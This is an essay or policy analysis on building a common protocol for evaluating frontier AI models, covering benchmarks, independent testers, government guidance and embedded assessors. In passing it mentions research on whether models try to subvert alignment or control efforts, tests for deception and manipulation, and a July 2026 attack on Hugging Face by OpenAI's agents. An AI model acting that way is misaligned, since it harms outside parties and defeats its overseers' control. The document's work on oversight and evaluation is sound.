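Developers could run a common protocol themselves, since they already have the models, the computing power and staff who know how to get good results. As a first step, they could agree on one method for each public benchmark and publish a joint report covering current and older models. Companies already give some thought to shared methods. *OpenAI Outlines Playbook for Third-Party AI Model Evaluations* (Ellis, 2026) describes OpenAI's guidance for outside testers, in which the company argues that simple question-and-answer tests are no longer adequate.

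The industry consortium MLCommons offers a precedent for developer-run tests. Its MLPerf benchmarks measure the speed of AI hardware and software, and companies run them on their own systems. Entries in the closed division must use a specified model and meet an accuracy target, while the open division allows more freedom. Other entrants can review the results before publication. A similar division would suit coding agents, with one ranking for models tested on a common scaffold and another for models tested on their developers' own scaffolds.

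AILuminate, MLCommons' benchmark for harmful answers, keeps its official prompts hidden, uses its own judge models and grades systems relative to reference models. Hidden prompts are harder to train for, but developers can't run the test themselves without seeing them. Whether test items are public or hidden therefore partly determines who can run a protocol.

Self-testing also lets a developer choose which version to submit, how many practice runs to do and when to stop looking for errors. Rivals have a strong motive to check these choices, but for closed models they would need access that the developer is unlikely to grant.

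### Independent testers and the example of car safety

An outside organisation could apply the same manifest to every company's model. Each developer would give the tester its model at least a week before release, and the tester would commit to publishing the results at launch. Companies that wanted to use their own scaffold could receive a second score alongside the standard one. Different organisations could specialise in areas such as coding, cybersecurity and biology.

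Euro NCAP has published crash-test ratings for new cars in this way since 1997. Car makers take part voluntarily because good ratings help sell cars. At first, they complained that the tests were too severe for any car to earn the top rating, but a Volvo earned it five months later. Euro NCAP has revised its tests repeatedly and marks ratings from different periods as not comparable.

The crash-test analogy is useful for versions and incentives but weaker for access and gaming. A crash tester has the car itself, while a hosted model stays on its developer's servers. Strengthening a car for a crash test usually makes it safer in similar crashes, but training a model on questions similar to the test's may improve its score without making it much better at anything else.

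Four rival companies have already cooperated with one evaluator during the same month. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning. The exercise assessed the risks from agents that the companies use internally, rather than ranking public models.

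Such cooperation can come with conditions. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post about the results. A common protocol would be more credible if companies agreed, before anyone knew the scores, that the results would be published.

### Governments and international guidance

Governments could require access or make test results a condition of public contracts. In the United States, CAISI expanded its testing agreements with AI companies in May 2026. At that point no law had established the centre permanently, according to Claims Journal (2026), and its previous director had been forced out within days of starting. A testing body whose role can change with each administration would struggle to maintain a protocol for years.

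In July 2026, the International Network published common guidance on automated evaluation. It builds on NIST's AI 800-2 and links to the initial public draft of that document. Testers who followed the guidance would have most of a manifest, because the Network asks them to record the model version, provider, exact code version and all relevant settings, and to keep full logs of the model's answers and the judge's decisions.

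The advice guides evaluators but does not set a common test. It leaves out the areas where a common safety protocol is most needed, such as attacks on safeguards, and refers readers elsewhere for problems specific to testing agents.

The Network's members have also tested models together, starting with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. Such exercises can show whether two institutes that follow the same instructions get the same result. A common protocol needs this check before anyone relies on it, because instructions that seem complete to the people who wrote them often leave another team to guess at missing details.

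### What embedded assessors are allowed to do

Anthropic and OpenAI have recently given some outside evaluators much deeper access, embedding them inside the company instead of having them test only the finished model. These agreements cover access and risk assessment rather than a common test.

Six METR employees at Anthropic have company equipment, office space and access to internal tools. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that they can publish without an Anthropic veto, but the company can require redactions of some sensitive findings. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

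OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements in November with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The assessors may examine internal models, source code and training data, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI引入四家独立机构开展AI安全评估*. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays.

Two of the pilots show how much the scope varies:

- **Apollo Research:** six people will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert efforts to align or control them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four areas of work, from training to use within the company. Apollo may publicly explain the limits on its access.
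- **Transluce:** its staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

Neither pilot involves giving other companies' models the same test, so even a thorough review of OpenAI's tests would not show how OpenAI's models compare with Anthropic's.

The access also falls short of the "employee level" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that the pilot did not meet Altman's commitment.

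Embedded assessors can find problems that a common test of released models would miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final model could not have caught the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on a company's monitoring and procedures, which no test of the model alone can measure.

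This is a good argument for having both repeatable tests and access. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, similarly said in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that repeatable tests matter as well as access. Embedded assessors could also fill the biggest gap in the manifest by confirming which weights, instructions and filters the company used in the common test, but nothing announced so far gives them that job.

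### Time, independence and incentives

Time is a serious obstacle to testing agents. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation runs each task six times, for a total of about 1,000 runs. This could in theory be done in a day, but it takes at least one to two weeks because software breaks, tasks need repairs and people have to review suspicious runs. METR doesn't have the capacity to test every notable model.

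A week's notice before release may be long enough for a test of simple questions but too short for a complex agent test. Developers could provide models earlier, or testers could publish the agent results after launch. Shared testing could also save money, since developers, buyers and independent groups now often run similar tests separately.

Independence is harder to guarantee. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. A testing body could reduce that dependence by combining funding from companies, governments and donors, with no single funder essential to its survival and no company representatives on its board.

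Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that financial rules are not enough. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges adds that METR is understaffed and that Anthropic could withdraw METR's access at any time.

A common protocol would answer part of this criticism, because a second organisation could repeat some of the tests and compare the results. Readers would not have to rely on one evaluator's judgement. That is much harder with an embedded assessment. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Scores and settings reveal less about how a company builds its models, so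 there is less reason to keep them secret. However, repeating a test would not stop a company from withdrawing access.

Companies also have a reason to avoid a common protocol, because without one they can choose the setup that makes a new model look best. The first company to accept independent tests could advertise its openness and point out that its rivals had refused. That advantage may not persuade a company that expects to score badly.

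Large customers, such as governments and banks, have more leverage because they could refuse to buy a model without results from an independent tester. That requirement would also give developers more reason to game the test, by training on similar tasks or by submitting a model that differs from the one customers get. The tester would therefore need private test items, limits on repeated testing, and the right to test the public product again after release.
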